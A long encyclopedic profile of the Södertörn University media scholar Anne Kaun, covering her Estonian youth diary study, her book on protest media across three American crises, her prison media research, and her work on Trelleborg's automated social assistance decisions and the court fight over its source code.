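# Anne Kaun: media and communication scholar at Södertörn University

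## Who is Anne Kaun, and how did she become a professor at Södertörn?

Anne Kaun is professor of media and communication studies at Södertörn University in Stockholm. She has held the post since 2020, according to the career list in Academia Europaea's *Anne Kaun*, her page at the European academy of scholars that elected her in 2024. FEPS's *Anne Kaun*, her profile at a Brussels think tank, lists her as director of the university's Hub for Digital Welfare Research and of a research cluster named the AI Welfare State. The hub is small. Its core team is Kaun, the doctoral students and postdocs on her projects and some affiliated members, who run seminars, workshops and conferences, according to Södertörn University's *About the research hub*. In 2021 the Knut and Alice Wallenberg Foundation, a large private funder of Swedish research, made her a Wallenberg Academy Fellow. She also co-hosts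 a podcast for media scholars with Staffan Ericson, who supervised her doctorate. Södertörn University's *Jubilee for the MKV Podcast* (2026) reported that they recorded its forty-ninth episode, on the history of handwriting, in March 2026.

Media and communication studies deals with how people and institutions make, spread and use messages, with the technologies and companies that carry them, and with their effects on public life. Welfare software is relevant to the field because officials are a link between citizens and the state, as the Knut and Alice Wallenberg Foundation's *Anne Kaun* puts it in presenting her fellowship, and automation changes that link. Automated decision-making is the use of software to make or prepare decisions about people that officials used to make. The program may decide a case alone, or it may gather the facts and propose an outcome for an official to approve.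 In Sweden, national agencies handle matters such as parental allowances, pensions, income tax and driving licences, where cases are numerous and often routine. Municipalities run the social services, including social assistance, the means-tested payment for people who cannot support themselves. Several of the national decisions have been automated for years. Municipal automation came later, and many municipalities have followed the "Trelleborg model", named after the town that automated its handling of social assistance applications in 2017.

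### From Leipzig to Stockholm

Before she worked in Sweden or researched welfare, Kaun took a Magister, the older German equivalent of a master's degree, in media and communication studies at the University of Leipzig. She also took a degree in European studies at the Technical University of Kaliningrad, in the Russian exclave between Poland and Lithuania. In 2007 the Party of European Socialists gave her its Willy Brandt prize for her results at the European Institute Klaus Mehnert. She then spent a year, 2007 to 2008, as a fellow at Destatis, Germany's Federal Statistical Office.

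In 2008 she moved to Sweden as a doctoral student. Her supervisors were Ericson, who worked at Södertörn, and Mats Ekström of the University of Gothenburg. During her doctorate she visited Goldsmiths College in London as a research student under Nick Couldry, a media sociologist whose ideas she uses throughout her dissertation. Örebro University, in cooperation with Södertörn, awarded her the PhD in June 2012. The thesis won an award from FSMK, the Swedish association for media and communication research, in 2013.

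From 2013 to 2015 she was a postdoctoral fellow at the Annenberg School for Communication at the University of Pennsylvania, while keeping a research post at Södertörn. At Annenberg she studied the forms media participation had taken in past crises. Södertörn made her assistant professor in 2015, associate professor in 2016 and full professor in 2020, eight years after her doctorate. She was a fellow at a media research institute in Hamburg from February to July 2022, according to Leibniz-HBI's *Anne Kaun*.

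She has also held office in the two main associations of her field. Her Södertörn University staff profile lists her as a student member of the board of the International Communication Association (ICA) from 2013 to 2015. In November 2014 the Communication and Democracy section of the European Communication Research and Education Association (ECREA) elected her vice-chair, and in summer 2017 she became vice-chair of the ICA's interest group on activism, communication and social justice.

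Her profiles disagree on a few details, none of which changes the outline of her career. The short biography at Academia Europaea lists her as chair of both groups, while the Södertörn page lists her as vice-chair, most likely because she moved up after the Södertörn page was written. Södertörn University dates the Goldsmiths stay to 2010 and Academia Europaea to 2010–2011. The longer span seems right, since she had a Swedish scholarship for study abroad in 2010/11. The Wallenberg fellowship appears under 2021, when the foundation chose her, and under 2023–2028 in her list of grants. HKW's *Anne Kaun* (2022), a speaker's note from a Berlin arts centre, still lists her as an associate professor in September 2022, two years after her promotion.

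### What the dissertation asked

In *Civic Experiences and Public Connection*, Kaun (2012) asked how young people in Estonia experience politics and citizenship, and what role the media play. The University of Tartu Press published a revised version the next year. Scholars had long argued over whether young people were giving up on democracy. Many in the early 2000s thought they were, while others answered that young people had merely turned from political parties and voting to petitions, boycotts and the internet.

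Estonia was a good place to study this because the optimistic view of technology should have held there if it held anywhere. The country introduced online voting in 2005 and published its legislation only on the internet. Yet in *Being a Young Citizen in Estonia*, Kaun (2013) cites survey figures showing that turnout at the last national election was 57 per cent, against an average of 73 per cent across the countries surveyed, and that only 2 per cent of people had protested, against an average of 6 per cent. A state website where citizens could propose laws received 359 proposals in 2001 but only 49 in 2005, and it closed in 2008. Estonia was also divided. Almost a quarter of the population considered themselves ethnic Russians, and 6.5 per cent of residents had no settled citizenship, which barred them from national elections but not local ones.

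Figures like these measure actions, but Kaun also wanted to study what comes before action or happens without it. She uses the broader term civic experience for any episode in which a person encounters public life as a citizen, whether or not they act. The term draws on a distinction between two German words that both translate as "experience". *Erfahrung* is experience accumulated over time, while *Erlebnis* is a single episode that stands out and gains meaning when one looks back on it. Civic experiences are of the second kind. Some involve doing something, such as voting or signing a petition. In others, a person only turns towards a matter of shared concern. Kaun, following Couldry and his colleagues, calls this orientation public connection.

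Two diarists show how Kaun distinguishes civic from non-civic diaries. Kajsa, a 23-year-old student in Tartu, wrote about animal rights, gay marriage and cuts to student funding, and posted a petition on Facebook that started an argument among her friends. She did little else about these issues, but Kaun counts nearly everything in her diary as civic. Helene, 26, wrote about travel, parties, a relationship and being short of money. Her job was precarious and Estonia was in a severe recession, but she never connected the two. Kaun classes her diary as non-civic because she treated her troubles as purely personal.

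The concept of public connection came from a British study by Couldry, Sonia Livingstone and Tim Markham, and Kaun changed it in two ways. The study assumed that people share an orientation to a world where common concerns get addressed. Kaun objected that this treats the common concerns as given, when people fight over what counts as one. One of her interviewees remarked that hardly any Estonian party represented the Russian-speaking minority, so its concerns could go unaddressed even when they involved national resources. Her objection draws on the political theorist Chantal Mouffe, who sees conflict as a permanent part of democracy rather than a breakdown of it. Couldry and his colleagues also supposed that public connection depends mainly on people consuming much the same media. Kaun thought it depends instead on the arguments people take part in, since two people could watch the same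 news and join quite different arguments.

### Twenty diaries

The fieldwork ran from March 2009 to March 2010. Twenty young adults kept open-ended online diaries, writing at least once a week for two months about whatever had concerned them or come up in talk with friends and family. (The period is two weeks in one passage of the book, but some of the printed entries come from weeks three and four.) Kaun added 39 in-depth interviews, some with diarists and others with people who had not kept a diary. The participants were mostly students, aged 18 to 29, from Tallinn, the university town of Tartu, and Narva, a largely Russian-speaking city on the Russian border.

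Kaun considered interviews and focus groups but felt that the researcher's questions would determine in advance what counted as political. Diarists can write about anything, so their choice of topics shows what seems to matter to them. Her article *Open-Ended Online Diaries* (2010) described the method and its drawbacks while the larger project was still under way. One drawback is that people have different ideas of what a diary is. Some participants began their entries with "Dear Anne". One woman who had missed two entries pasted in pages from her private diary. Another participant, Toomas, wrote as if for a blog and was disappointed to learn that only Kaun would read his entries. Several participants also told her that they had tried to write something useful for her research, so the diaries may overstate how much public issues concerned them in their daily lives.

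Out of this material she drew three forms of public connection.

The first is critical. Nobody had asked the diarists about particular media, but most brought up the news, usually to complain about it. Kristjan wrote that the mainstream media did not inform him well enough to exercise his rights as a citizen. Kaun sorted the responses to such dissatisfaction using the economist Albert Hirschman's distinction between voice and exit. Kristjan chose voice by planning a website that would explain politics in depth and in plain language. Maksim stopped following the news, a form of exit, because it seemed to him negative, illusory and repetitive. Kaun called people like him "disconnectors", which slightly overstates how cut off they were, since they still heard about events from relatives, friends and Twitter.

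Playful connection is based on pleasure instead of duty. Pille, who voted in the 2009 local elections and found the campaign silly, turned her interest in politics into play by designing a humorous political board game. Play could also lead to politics, as when Riina's chat about the television cook Jamie Oliver turned into the question of why everyone needs a university degree. Jokes about the financial crisis combined the two. Kaun contrasts the Oliver entry and others like it with the British study, which found no diarist who moved from celebrity talk to an issue needing public resolution. The Oliver entry is weak evidence of a contradiction, since Riina seems to have been thinking about life choices at least as much as about education policy. Anna, a student in Narva, fits the category even less clearly. Kaun traces her dancing, reading and travel to an orientation towards Germany and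 other countries. Anna clearly wanted to leave Narva, but it is hard to say what shared concern she was connecting to.

The third form, historical connection, concerns the past as a source of conflict between Estonians and Russian-speakers. Its main symbol was the Bronze Soldier, a Soviet war memorial that the government moved out of central Tallinn in April 2007, setting off riots. Many Estonians associated it with occupation, while many Russian-speakers associated it with victory over Nazi Germany. Viktor, an interviewee of Ukrainian background, had laid flowers there as a child and was in the crowd that the police dispersed. He recalled that many Russian-speakers had supported independence from the Soviet Union, a shared history that the dispute had obscured. Most participants attributed the division to the different histories the two groups learned at school and from the media, and thought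 the country needed a common story. Kaun was uneasy about this idea. It was also the official integration policy, which she read as leaving little room for the minority's own version of history.

### Starting from people, not from media

Kaun describes her approach as non-media-centric. In a media-centric study, the researcher picks a medium, such as Facebook or the evening news, and looks at how it affects its users. Kaun instead began with people's concerns and looked at where media turned up among them. For example, Jaan, a 27-year-old software engineer in Tartu, wrote in one entry that newspaper reports about Guantánamo upset him so much that he wished he had not read them. In another, an e-mail from a friend who had moved to Sweden made him think about how little security Estonia offered against crime or loss of income. Both entries are about public matters, but a study of newspaper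 readers would have missed the second because news coverage did not prompt it. Kaun concluded that media were an important source of civic experience for these young people but not the only one. Her article *Mapping civic experiences in Estonia* (2012) presents the approach as a way to get past the stale choice between hopes and fears about how media affect democracy.

The diaries supported that case better than the interviews did. In the interviews, Kaun asked directly how the media had covered the financial crisis, and she introduced the subject of Estonians and Russians with a newspaper article about a Russian student who had rebuked Russia's ambassador. Her evidence for historical connection comes mainly from the interviews, and she grants that this form was less participant-driven than the other two. But the interviewees brought up the Bronze Soldier without being asked about it.

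The sample is small and unrepresentative. Kaun had wanted the diarists to reflect the ethnic mix of the three cities, but 17 of the 20 were Estonian, two were Ukrainian and one was Russian. Only two lived in Narva, and thirteen were women. The interviews partly corrected the ethnic imbalance, as 18 of the 39 interviewees were Russian. Nearly all the participants were highly educated and used the internet heavily. The study therefore cannot be used to estimate how common any of the three forms is among young Estonians, or whether Russian-speakers criticise the news more or less than others do, and it does not cover young people who left school early. Kaun says she did not intend to give a representative picture of Estonian youth or offer policy advice.

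Twenty diaries can show that something exists and how it works from the inside. A survey that recorded only votes, memberships and protests would have counted much of Kajsa's diary as inactivity. Only three of the twenty diarists took part in conventional politics by voting, campaigning or belonging to a party, while eleven engaged in or reflected on looser forms such as petitions, volunteering or political talk. These numbers are small, but they don't fit the picture of an indifferent generation, though people who had agreed to write weekly about their concerns were never likely to be indifferent.

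But parties and politicians rarely appeared in the stories of public connection. Kaun interpreted this as a growing gap between representatives and the people they represent, not as a loss of interest in politics. She ended the book by proposing that researchers study this gap next, and gave the example of the Occupy movement, which had largely dismissed party politics.

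## What did she argue about protest movements and prisons?

Kaun's book *Crisis and Critique* (2016) compares American protest movements from three economic crises: unemployed workers in the Great Depression, New York tenants on rent strike in the early 1970s, and Occupy Wall Street, whose members camped in Manhattan's financial district in 2011, after the 2008 crash. She mainly argues that activists' media have become much faster while democratic decision-making has stayed slow, and that this mismatch hurts movements. The title comes from *Krise und Kritik*, a journal that Walter Benjamin and Bertolt Brecht planned but never published.

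### Three movements and their media

The unemployed workers gave radio talks and wrote their own bulletins, leaflets, brochures and shop papers, which they produced using tools such as the mimeograph, a cheap duplicating machine, and handed out in factories. This took a lot of effort, but a side benefit was that the workers spent plenty of time together while writing, distributing and reading the material, as Laajalahti (2017) explains in *A Historical Analysis of Media Practices and Technologies in Protest Movements*, her review of the book.

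The tenants of the 1970s still drew posters and banners together, but they also had to deal with newspapers, radio and television. The Metropolitan Council on Housing, a tenants' organisation, ran workshops to make its members' media work more professional. People still produced media largely in groups, but they no longer consumed it that way because they now watched television at home.

Occupy's camp in Zuccotti Park was as physical as anything the unemployed had organised in the 1930s, but activists also constantly posted tweets, memes, films and live video. One person with a phone could make, spread and follow this material without meeting anybody.

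### Fast media and slow politics

Kaun organises the comparison by time, space and speed. Speed combines the other two, since it is movement through space in a given time. Media can give people the experience of a shared timeframe, but they also set a pace. In her account, that pace went from the mechanical speed of the 1930s to the "perpetual flow" of the 1970s and then to digital immediacy. The spaces of protest changed too. The unemployed met face to face, and the tenants combined meetings with television. Occupy still needed its park, but online support became so central that common public spaces declined.

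Participatory democracy takes a long time because people have to meet, listen to one another and agree. Social media reward a steady supply of new material, so a movement that wants outside attention has to keep producing it. Kaun uses the term communicative capitalism for an economy in which a message has value because it circulates, whatever its content. Activists who keep up with this pace therefore contribute to the system they oppose. The pace of their media work also diverges more and more from the pace of their politics. She thinks protest in the digital age makes it harder to build lasting organisations.

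Kaun discusses four ways a movement can respond to the media, which the sociologist Dieter Rucht had distinguished: adapting to them, abstaining from them, attacking them and building alternatives. Hardly any of the activists abstained from fast media, and Kaun does not recommend abstaining or see using only slow media as a solution. She is more hopeful about activists who archive their own protests, because they gain some control over how history is written. She also discusses TechOp, a group that ran technical infrastructure for Occupy, as a sign that activists can set a different pace. But that work requires specialist skills and excludes people who lack them, which is a problem for a movement that wants everyone to take part.

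Both reviewers liked the historical approach. Xiang (2017), in *The Trapped Critique of Critical Media Practices in Protest Movements*, thought it corrected a field absorbed in social media and new terminology. Laajalahti found that comparing real cases from three periods made an abstract subject concrete, and praised Kaun for also asking how protest had changed the media. Laajalahti's complaints were mostly about method. She thought Kaun had not properly explained why she chose these three movements and three categories, or how she selected her archive material and interviewees. Both reviewers noticed that every case was American. Xiang added that Kaun connects the new sense of space with globalisation but does not develop the point.

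Three cases from one country are enough to support part of Kaun's argument. Her interviews with Occupy activists can establish that fast media clashed with slow decisions in at least one movement. Staying in one country also helps because the political system varies less between the cases than it would between, say, New York and Cairo.

The cases are not enough to show that faster media caused the changes Kaun describes. Each period has one movement and one set of media, and much else changed too. Communist activists took part in the hunger marches of the 1930s, and the tenants could put pressure on landlords by withholding rent. Occupy had neither a party nor an obvious bargaining tool, which might explain its short life as well as Twitter does. Comparing a second country would have helped. Spanish protesters occupied squares in 2011 and used much the same platforms, yet some of them later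 helped build a political party, Podemos, which suggests that fast media do not rule out lasting organisation.

Kaun returned to the subject in 2018, when she and Julie Uldam of Copenhagen Business School edited a journal issue on digital activism. In their introduction, they criticised research in the field for ignoring history and for assuming that digital technology works the same way everywhere.

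### Prisoners as media workers

Xiang also objected that *Crisis and Critique* concentrated on people who use fast media and said little about the assembly-line workers and programmers who make them possible. Kaun's research on prisons is partly about such workers, though she started from a different interest. In *BredowCast 76*, a podcast from Leibniz-HBI, the Hamburg institute where she was a visiting researcher, she explained that she had wanted to study places where people have very little access to media and soon settled on prisons.

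She did this work with Fredrik Stiernstedt, a media scholar at Södertörn. After several articles, they published an open-access book with MIT Press, *Prison Media* (Kaun and Stiernstedt, 2023). Its main claims are that prisoners work as media labourers, that prisons serve as testing grounds for technologies the public later adopts, and that the prison is itself a medium. In *The Prison Media Complex*, Stiernstedt and Kaun (2021) use the title phrase for the ties between prisons and the media and communication industry. They adapted it from "prison industrial complex", which critics of the American system commonly use for the shared interests of government and business in imprisonment. Their evidence came from Swedish prison archives, freedom of information requests, a practitioners' conference in Lisbon and two security trade fairs, one British and one American.

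The factory at Kumla prison in Sweden produces the newsstands that hold newspapers and magazines in grocery shops and kiosks across the country. In 2018 the Swedish prison service had at least 37 media and communication companies in its customer register, including the broadcaster Sveriges Television and the newspaper *Dagens Nyheter*. The register lists customers but not their orders, so some of the 37 may not have bought media equipment.

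In the article, Stiernstedt and Kaun call the role of prison labour in the media industry "rather limited" overall, though they use the word "essential" about the post-war period. Their publisher also describes prison work as "essential" to the development of media infrastructures. Their figures better support "rather limited", and media work seems to have mattered more to the prisons than to the media. It made up about 10 per cent of industrial production in Swedish prisons, and orders from the post office and the state telephone company fell from 12 per cent of all orders in 1970 to 6 per cent in 1974. In 1976 a company selling ready-built houses bought more than twice as much from the prisons as those two customers combined.

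In autumn 2019, about ten women in a Finnish prison were sorting business articles for Vainu, a start-up that needed labelled text to train its AI. One task was to decide whether an article mentioning Apple was about the company or the fruit. Vainu had trouble finding people who knew Finnish and would do such work for low pay. The prisoners earned €4.26 a day, slightly more than for packaging. Tuukka Lehtiniemi and Minna Ruckenstein of the University of Helsinki studied this arrangement and presented it on a conference panel with Kaun, which was published as *In the Shadows of the Digital Economy* (Kaun, Velkova and colleagues, 2020). Lehtiniemi and Ruckenstein did not regard the work as simple exploitation, because the prisoners chose it and the prison administration hoped that using computers would help them return to civilian life.

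Kaun, Stiernstedt and the librarian Alexis Logsdon took a darker view on the same panel. They saw digital labour in prisons as an extreme form of the isolation and invisibility that online pieceworkers experience elsewhere. They also counted being tracked as work, since it generates data that digital systems need. That definition of work is too broad, because a prisoner whose phone call is recorded is not performing a task for a wage, as a prisoner who labels articles is. One can object to a company profiting from the recording without calling it labour.

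### The building as a medium

The claim that a prison is a medium is based on the idea that a building's layout can help people communicate or stop them, as Kaun said in the Leibniz-HBI podcast. In the late nineteenth century, isolation was part of the punishment, and prisons largely kept inmates from one another and from the outside world. Prisons today usually have communal spaces and give inmates access to television and books.

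Sweden's post-war prisons were designed around work. Kumla and Hall were "factory prisons", and a former head of the prison service said its architectural committee's motto was to build the factory first and then the prison that belongs to it. Outside Kaun's research, Alexander's *Rewiring the Prison* (2020) gives a clearer example of a building used to control communication. In the early twentieth century, a warden at Leavenworth, a federal prison in Kansas, allowed long hours of radio, but only through individual headsets wired into the cells. The prisoners could hear the outside world without gathering in one place, where they might have organised.

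One could call a school or an open-plan office a medium on the same grounds, so the claim doesn't set prisons apart. Seeing prisons as media is still useful, because deciding who can talk to whom is a large part of running one. It also makes it easier to see why it matters that, as Kaun reported, some American prisons have completely replaced visits with video calls to save money.

### Did prison technology reach the public?

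Stiernstedt and Kaun argue that prisons are a testing ground where companies can develop products because privacy matters less there, and that some of these products later reach everyone else. Their best-known example is the ankle monitor, which they say developed into Fitbits and other self-tracking devices. The announcement for Kaun's 2024 talk *Prison Media* at a Berlin conference repeated the publisher's line that there is "a fine line between ankle monitors and Fitbits".

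*Policing the Borders of An Empire*, a dissertation on the history of tagging in the United States, dates electronic monitoring to 1960 and notes that its developers intended it as a humane alternative to imprisonment, so the ankle monitor did not begin inside prisons. As evidence of a link to the Fitbit, Kaun and Stiernstedt's conference abstract *Dispersões digitais* cites patents that connect correctional technology with self-tracking. Patents can show that two devices use related techniques, but they don't establish that one grew out of the other. Pedometers and athletes' heart-rate monitors seem more likely ancestors of the Fitbit.

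The abstract has a better idea, which the two call mobile incarceration. Sweden first tested ankle monitoring in the 1990s and is now expanding it because its prisons are full. People serve their sentences at home, on a strict timetable of work, training and therapy, so in effect the prison moves into the home. This point about how far punishment can spread doesn't depend on any link to the Fitbit.

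Electronic monitoring spread from criminal punishment to immigration enforcement. It was established in American criminal justice before immigration authorities adopted it, according to The Flaw's *From Walls to Shackles*. The Nation (2025) reported that the US immigration agency ICE had since moved from ankle monitors to an app that checks people's faces, and that in 2023 it announced tests of a wrist-worn GPS device. This is the clearest case of a technology leaving the penal system, but the people monitored were still under state control and did not choose it as customers.

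Stiernstedt and Kaun observe that many American prisoners can use the telephone only if they let the prison record them, and that companies can use the recordings to train voice recognition software with commercial uses. But the US Defense Department funded the technology's early development to track terrorists, according to GlobalSpec's *Prisons building an inmate voice database using voice recognition technology*, and prisons bought it later. The Intercept (2019) found that one company's system could identify people who had never been in prison but talked to prisoners, and that New York and Texas kept the voice prints of people they had released. Again, the people affected outside prison were targets of a prison system rather than users of a product that had started in one.

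The remaining examples are mixed. Stiernstedt and Kaun connect the radio tags that guards use to count prisoners with Amazon warehouse workers' scanners, but similar uses do not prove a common origin. Contraband detectors came from the health sector, but they became portable in prisons before companies worried about industrial espionage adopted them, so prisons did contribute an improvement. Photography, the publisher's early example, is a poor one, since portrait studios were serving paying customers by the early 1840s.

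Plenty of technology has moved into prisons from other sectors. Telub, the company that supplied Swedish prisons with surveillance cameras in the 1960s and 1970s, began as a branch of the military. Martin (2025), in *The birth of the digital prison*, traces American digital monitoring to the 1990s, when engineers and entrepreneurs at a national laboratory, the telephone company AT&T and a small Florida start-up set out to reuse infrastructure built for telecommunications. Stiernstedt and Kaun themselves write that technologies move in both directions and change as they move between sectors. Their account fits the evidence much better than the publisher's claim that the public later adopts technologies invented in prisons.

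### The smart prison

Kaun and Stiernstedt's 2020 article *Doing time the smart way?* is about the "smart prison", a facility that uses sensors, cameras and software to do much of the guarding and managing of inmates. Stiernstedt and Kaun later reported that Hong Kong had opened the first one. Prisons in Asia and Europe were testing facial recognition, wristbands that measure heart rate, and robot guards with infrared cameras. Supporters talked of a "prison without guards", which would also spend less on salaries.

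In Sweden the case for digital prisons was partly humane. Scandinavian prison policy follows a principle of normality, which holds that life inside should resemble life outside as far as possible. If ordinary life is digital, prisoners need digital skills and some contact with the internet. Advocates could therefore promise both rehabilitation and closer surveillance from the same plans. "Digital" had a broad meaning in these discussions and could even cover prisoners handling electronic waste. In 2018 Sweden's innovation agency funded a project to create "testbeds" in the prison service with industry and academic partners, so at least in this case the idea of using prisons as a testing ground came from the authorities themselves.

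Kaun carried her interest in time from the protest book into her work on prisons. A guard usually reacts once a fight has started, but a system that continuously monitors faces and heart rates could in theory warn staff beforehand, so that they act on a prediction of what someone might do. This brought Kaun close to the subject of automated decision-making, because software that flags a prisoner as a risk prepares a decision that a guard used to make alone.

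Much of this was still only being promoted at trade fairs when she and Stiernstedt were writing, and sales pitches are weak evidence of what happens in prisons. The market has since become more concrete. *Technology Before, During, and After Incarceration* (Eiger, Hansen and colleagues, 2026) catalogued 122 products from 53 companies that advertised at an American corrections congress in September 2025. The products included chatbots that assess prisoners or find information to help staff decide where to place them. These chatbots are less spectacular than a robot guard and closer to office work, where Kaun was also finding automation in the Swedish welfare state.

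## How did she come to study automated welfare decisions?

Kaun began studying welfare automation because of her work on social media, according to the Knut and Alice Wallenberg Foundation's *Automated decision-making challenges trust in authorities*, which draws on an interview with her. The public knew that algorithms controlled what appeared on social platforms, and this could cause distrust. She wanted to know what would happen when public authorities started using similar tools.

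She first published in the area with Julia Velkova, a digital media scholar then at the University of Helsinki. In 2019 they published an article about Google's image search, and a survey of automation in Sweden that included a short paragraph on social assistance in Trelleborg.

### Correcting a search engine

In *Algorithmic resistance*, Velkova and Kaun (2019) asked how users could respond to algorithms, at a time when most research treated users as victims. They studied the case of Johanna Burai, a Swedish design student who searched Google Images for a hand in 2015 and found only white hands and pictograms. A friend who ran the same search in South Africa got the same result. A search for "African hand" returned white hands holding black ones or reaching towards them.

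Burai could not change Google's code, but she learned that its ranking favoured pictures that appeared on prominent websites. She photographed six hands belonging to non-white friends, put the pictures on a site named World White Web and sent out a press release. The magazine *Dazed*, BuzzFeed and others covered the campaign and helped spread them. Within months, several of the pictures were among the top results.

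Velkova and Kaun call this "repair". Burai corrected the software's output afterwards by using the ranking rules for her own purpose, and did not change the software itself. They describe such resistance as complicit because it accepts Google's power to decide what people see. They also acknowledge that the campaign changed the results of only one search, depended on traditional media and used a method that extremists could use too.

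The pictures were new, so the campaign almost certainly put them at the top. It is less clear whether this was resistance. *Avoiding While Gaming, Optimizing While Taming* (2025), a review of research on the subject, argues that scholars often romanticise resistance and that disrupting an algorithm can stabilise it. Burai's campaign fits that description, since it gave Google a less embarrassing page of results without Google having to change anything.

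Repair also requires an output that anyone can inspect. Burai could search for "hand" as often as she liked and watch the ranking change. When a program refuses someone's application for social assistance, that person sees only the one decision. People who wanted to challenge welfare software therefore had to ask the authorities for information.

### Asking 321 agencies

The survey was a chapter in a European report by AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin organisation that monitors automated decision-making. Kaun and Velkova's *Sweden* covered topics ranging from national AI strategy to a product that detects dyslexia from children's eye movements. Its most important point for Kaun's later work was that Swedish law had explicitly allowed national agencies, but not municipalities, to make decisions automatically since July 2018. Municipal software could only propose a decision, which an official had to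 approve and take responsibility for. Kaun and Velkova concluded that Trelleborg's system was illegal.

For the next edition, Kaun and Gabriela Taranu tried to find out how common automation was (*Sweden*, 2020). In November 2019, they sent freedom of information requests to 321 government agencies and supporting units. The request's wording, given in Kaun's slides *Tracking algorithms in the social welfare system* (2020), covered all automated decisions that directly affected a person and used data about that person. It expressly included robotic process automation, software that carries out repetitive office tasks by fixed rules and does not learn from data.

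Replies came from 213 of the 321, while 84 did not answer in time and 24 could not be reached. Only 15 said they used automated decision-making, mostly robotic process automation or similar workflows.

The figure of 15 is hard to interpret because agencies understood the term differently. Several asked what it meant. Some counted only robotic process automation, while others included the algorithms of the social media they used for publicity. The figure also doesn't measure how many people automation affects, since the leading users included the Tax Agency, the Pensions Agency and the Social Insurance Agency, which together deal with most of the population. The agencies' disagreement about the term may have been more useful to Kaun than the figure, because she made such disagreements the subject of her work on Trelleborg.

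The chapter also explains why the Public Employment Service automated decisions. The agency lost about 2.9 billion kronor of its budget in 2019, laid off 1,700 people and closed offices. It had already planned to automate more decisions, but after the cuts it needed to in order to cope with its workload. One of its systems rated companies that wanted a subsidy for hiring long-term unemployed people. Eligible companies were rated green, those an official had to check were yellow, and ineligible ones were red. An interviewee told Kaun and Taranu that caseworkers had little room to challenge the rating.

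### Data and the values of the welfare state

In 2020 Kaun also published a more general argument with Lina Dencik, co-director of the Data Justice Lab at Cardiff University. They edited a collection of articles on datafication, which means turning social life into data that can be stored, compared and acted on, and wrote their own article with the same title. The idea came from a Nordic workshop series that Kaun had organised with Rikke Andreassen and Kaarina Nikunen. The three also wrote an article on datafication in employment services, public service media and prisons, according to Roskilde University's *New Research into Datafication in the Nordic Countries*, so her interest in the smart prison carried over into the new subject.

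Dencik and Kaun summarised their case in the UC Press interview *Datafication and the Welfare State*. They accepted that welfare states have always collected information about their populations, but argued that datafication brings in values that conflict with solidarity, universal access and decommodification, the principle that people should be able to live decently without depending on the market. If an authority gives each unemployed person a risk score, for example, unemployment starts to look like a personal problem that calls for an individual remedy. The surveillance that supplies the data also follows existing inequalities. Public services that depend on digital platforms also depend on the commercial interests of the platforms' owners.

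This argument works best for systems that predict what people will do, and it fits Trelleborg less well. The software there applied fixed rules and gave nobody a risk score, and the municipality owned it. Social assistance was also means-tested long before anyone automated it, so officials had always checked applicants' finances.

### What the Trelleborg software does

Trelleborg, in the far south of Sweden, has about 46,000 residents. According to the OECD's Observatory of Public Sector Innovation, it introduced online applications for social assistance in 2015, two years before it automated the decisions.

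AlgorithmWatch's *Central authorities slow to react as Sweden’s cities embrace automation of welfare* explains how this worked in early 2020. A caseworker assessed first-time applicants in person. After that, they had to reapply every month. If they did so online, the software compared their stated income and expenses with the previous month's. It also fetched information such as tax records and student loans from a database that combined data from seven agencies. If their situation had changed significantly, the software passed the case to a caseworker. Otherwise, it applied its rules and approved or refused the application.

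Kaun and Velkova wrote in their chapter that the software decided new applications, but in a later article on the case, Kaun agrees with AlgorithmWatch that caseworkers handled those. The software decided only about one in three reapplications, so only some of Trelleborg's social assistance decisions can fairly be called "fully automated".

The municipality said that decisions that had taken up to two days now took less than a minute. It cut the number of caseworkers processing applications from eleven to three, and said this freed staff to meet people in person. In 2017, 450 people stopped relying on social assistance, compared with about 168 five years earlier. The municipality did not attribute the increase to the software alone, because it was also running a broad programme to get long-term unemployed people into work.

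Critics worried that applicants would lose individual assessment. Lupita Svensson, a social work researcher at Lund University, told AlgorithmWatch that the law had originally given social workers a lot of discretion, which is lost when the law is turned into code. Trelleborg answered that every applicant had met a caseworker and that a person looked at any new circumstances. This answer is reasonable where nothing has changed, but the software can only detect changes that appear in a form or a database, and a child's problems at home may appear in neither.

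Caseworkers in Kungsbacka similarly feared that a system focused on getting parents into work would miss problems affecting children. When the municipality introduced the Trelleborg model in 2018, 12 of its 16 social workers left in protest. They were also objecting to a reorganisation that moved social assistance from the social services to the employment department. Kungsbacka had still not fully automated its decisions by early 2020, so the departures are evidence of strong opposition to the model but don't show how well the software worked.

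### The complaint and the court case

The union Akademikerförbundet SSR, whose members include social workers, was the first to ask questions. In June 2018 its chief economist, Simon Vinge, asked Trelleborg how the system made decisions. He wanted "meaningful information", a phrase from the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, and the union insisted that someone who could not code should be able to understand it. The municipality met with him and showed him a short film. He then asked for screenshots of what caseworkers saw in the program.

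In September 2019 he complained to the Parliamentary Ombudsman, who can criticise an authority but not punish it. In one passage of her article, Kaun dates the complaint to 2018, but that was the year of the request. He received some screenshots and a flow chart only after he complained. He said he still did not know what would lead the software to refuse an application. Trelleborg maintained that it had provided everything he asked for.

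Meanwhile Freddi Ramel, a journalist at Swedish public radio, wanted the source code itself. Trelleborg refused, and the Danish company that had written the program referred him back to the municipality. He relied on the principle of public access, which has given Swedes the right to see official documents since 1766. The municipality argued that the code was not an official document and that it was a trade secret.

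On 21 February 2020 an administrative court of appeal ruled in Ramel's favour. It reasoned that the developers had made the software specifically for Trelleborg, which owned it, so no company still held it as a commercial product. It also found that releasing the code would not harm any individual.

The accounts differ on how far the ruling went. AlgorithmWatch reported that the judges had declared the code an official document, and Kaun and Taranu also thought the principle of public access fully covered it. But Kaun (2026), in *AI*, an essay on bureaucracy, writes that the court took no clear position on this. The passages she had quoted earlier from the ruling support her later view, since they are about ownership and harm. The court presumably treated the code as an official document, or it could not have ordered its release, but it does not seem to have laid down a general rule. This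 matters for other municipalities, because a company that licenses its program to one town and still sells it elsewhere could argue that publication would damage its business.

After the ruling, journalists from the weekly *Dagens Samhälle* also requested the code. Trelleborg forwarded the request to the Danish company, which sent the journalists the files without removing the names and personal identity numbers of about 250 people, or information about home care for the elderly. The data had apparently been in the code since 2017. (Kaun and Taranu call the newspaper *Dagens Industri*, but J++'s *Algorithm investigations* (2020), by the data journalists who examined the code, confirms that it was *Dagens Samhälle*.) Trelleborg reported the leak and began investigating how it had happened.

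The court had found that releasing the code would harm no individual, but the release exposed the names of 250 people. This shows that neither the municipality nor its supplier knew what was in the program they were running. The exposure does not make the ruling wrong, because someone could have removed the names before the release.

The code was also hard to understand. It had 136,000 lines in 127 files, some of which seemed to contain rules no longer in use. AlgorithmWatch found that one could slowly work out a rough decision tree, but could not be certain what the rules meant without the data they used. Vinge said that having the code changed nothing. His own request had been more useful, since applicants need to know why they were refused, which they could not learn from the code. By autumn 2020 the Ombudsman had still not answered him. Kaun reports in her 2026 essay that the Ombudsman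 eventually sided with the union and called for the material to be released.

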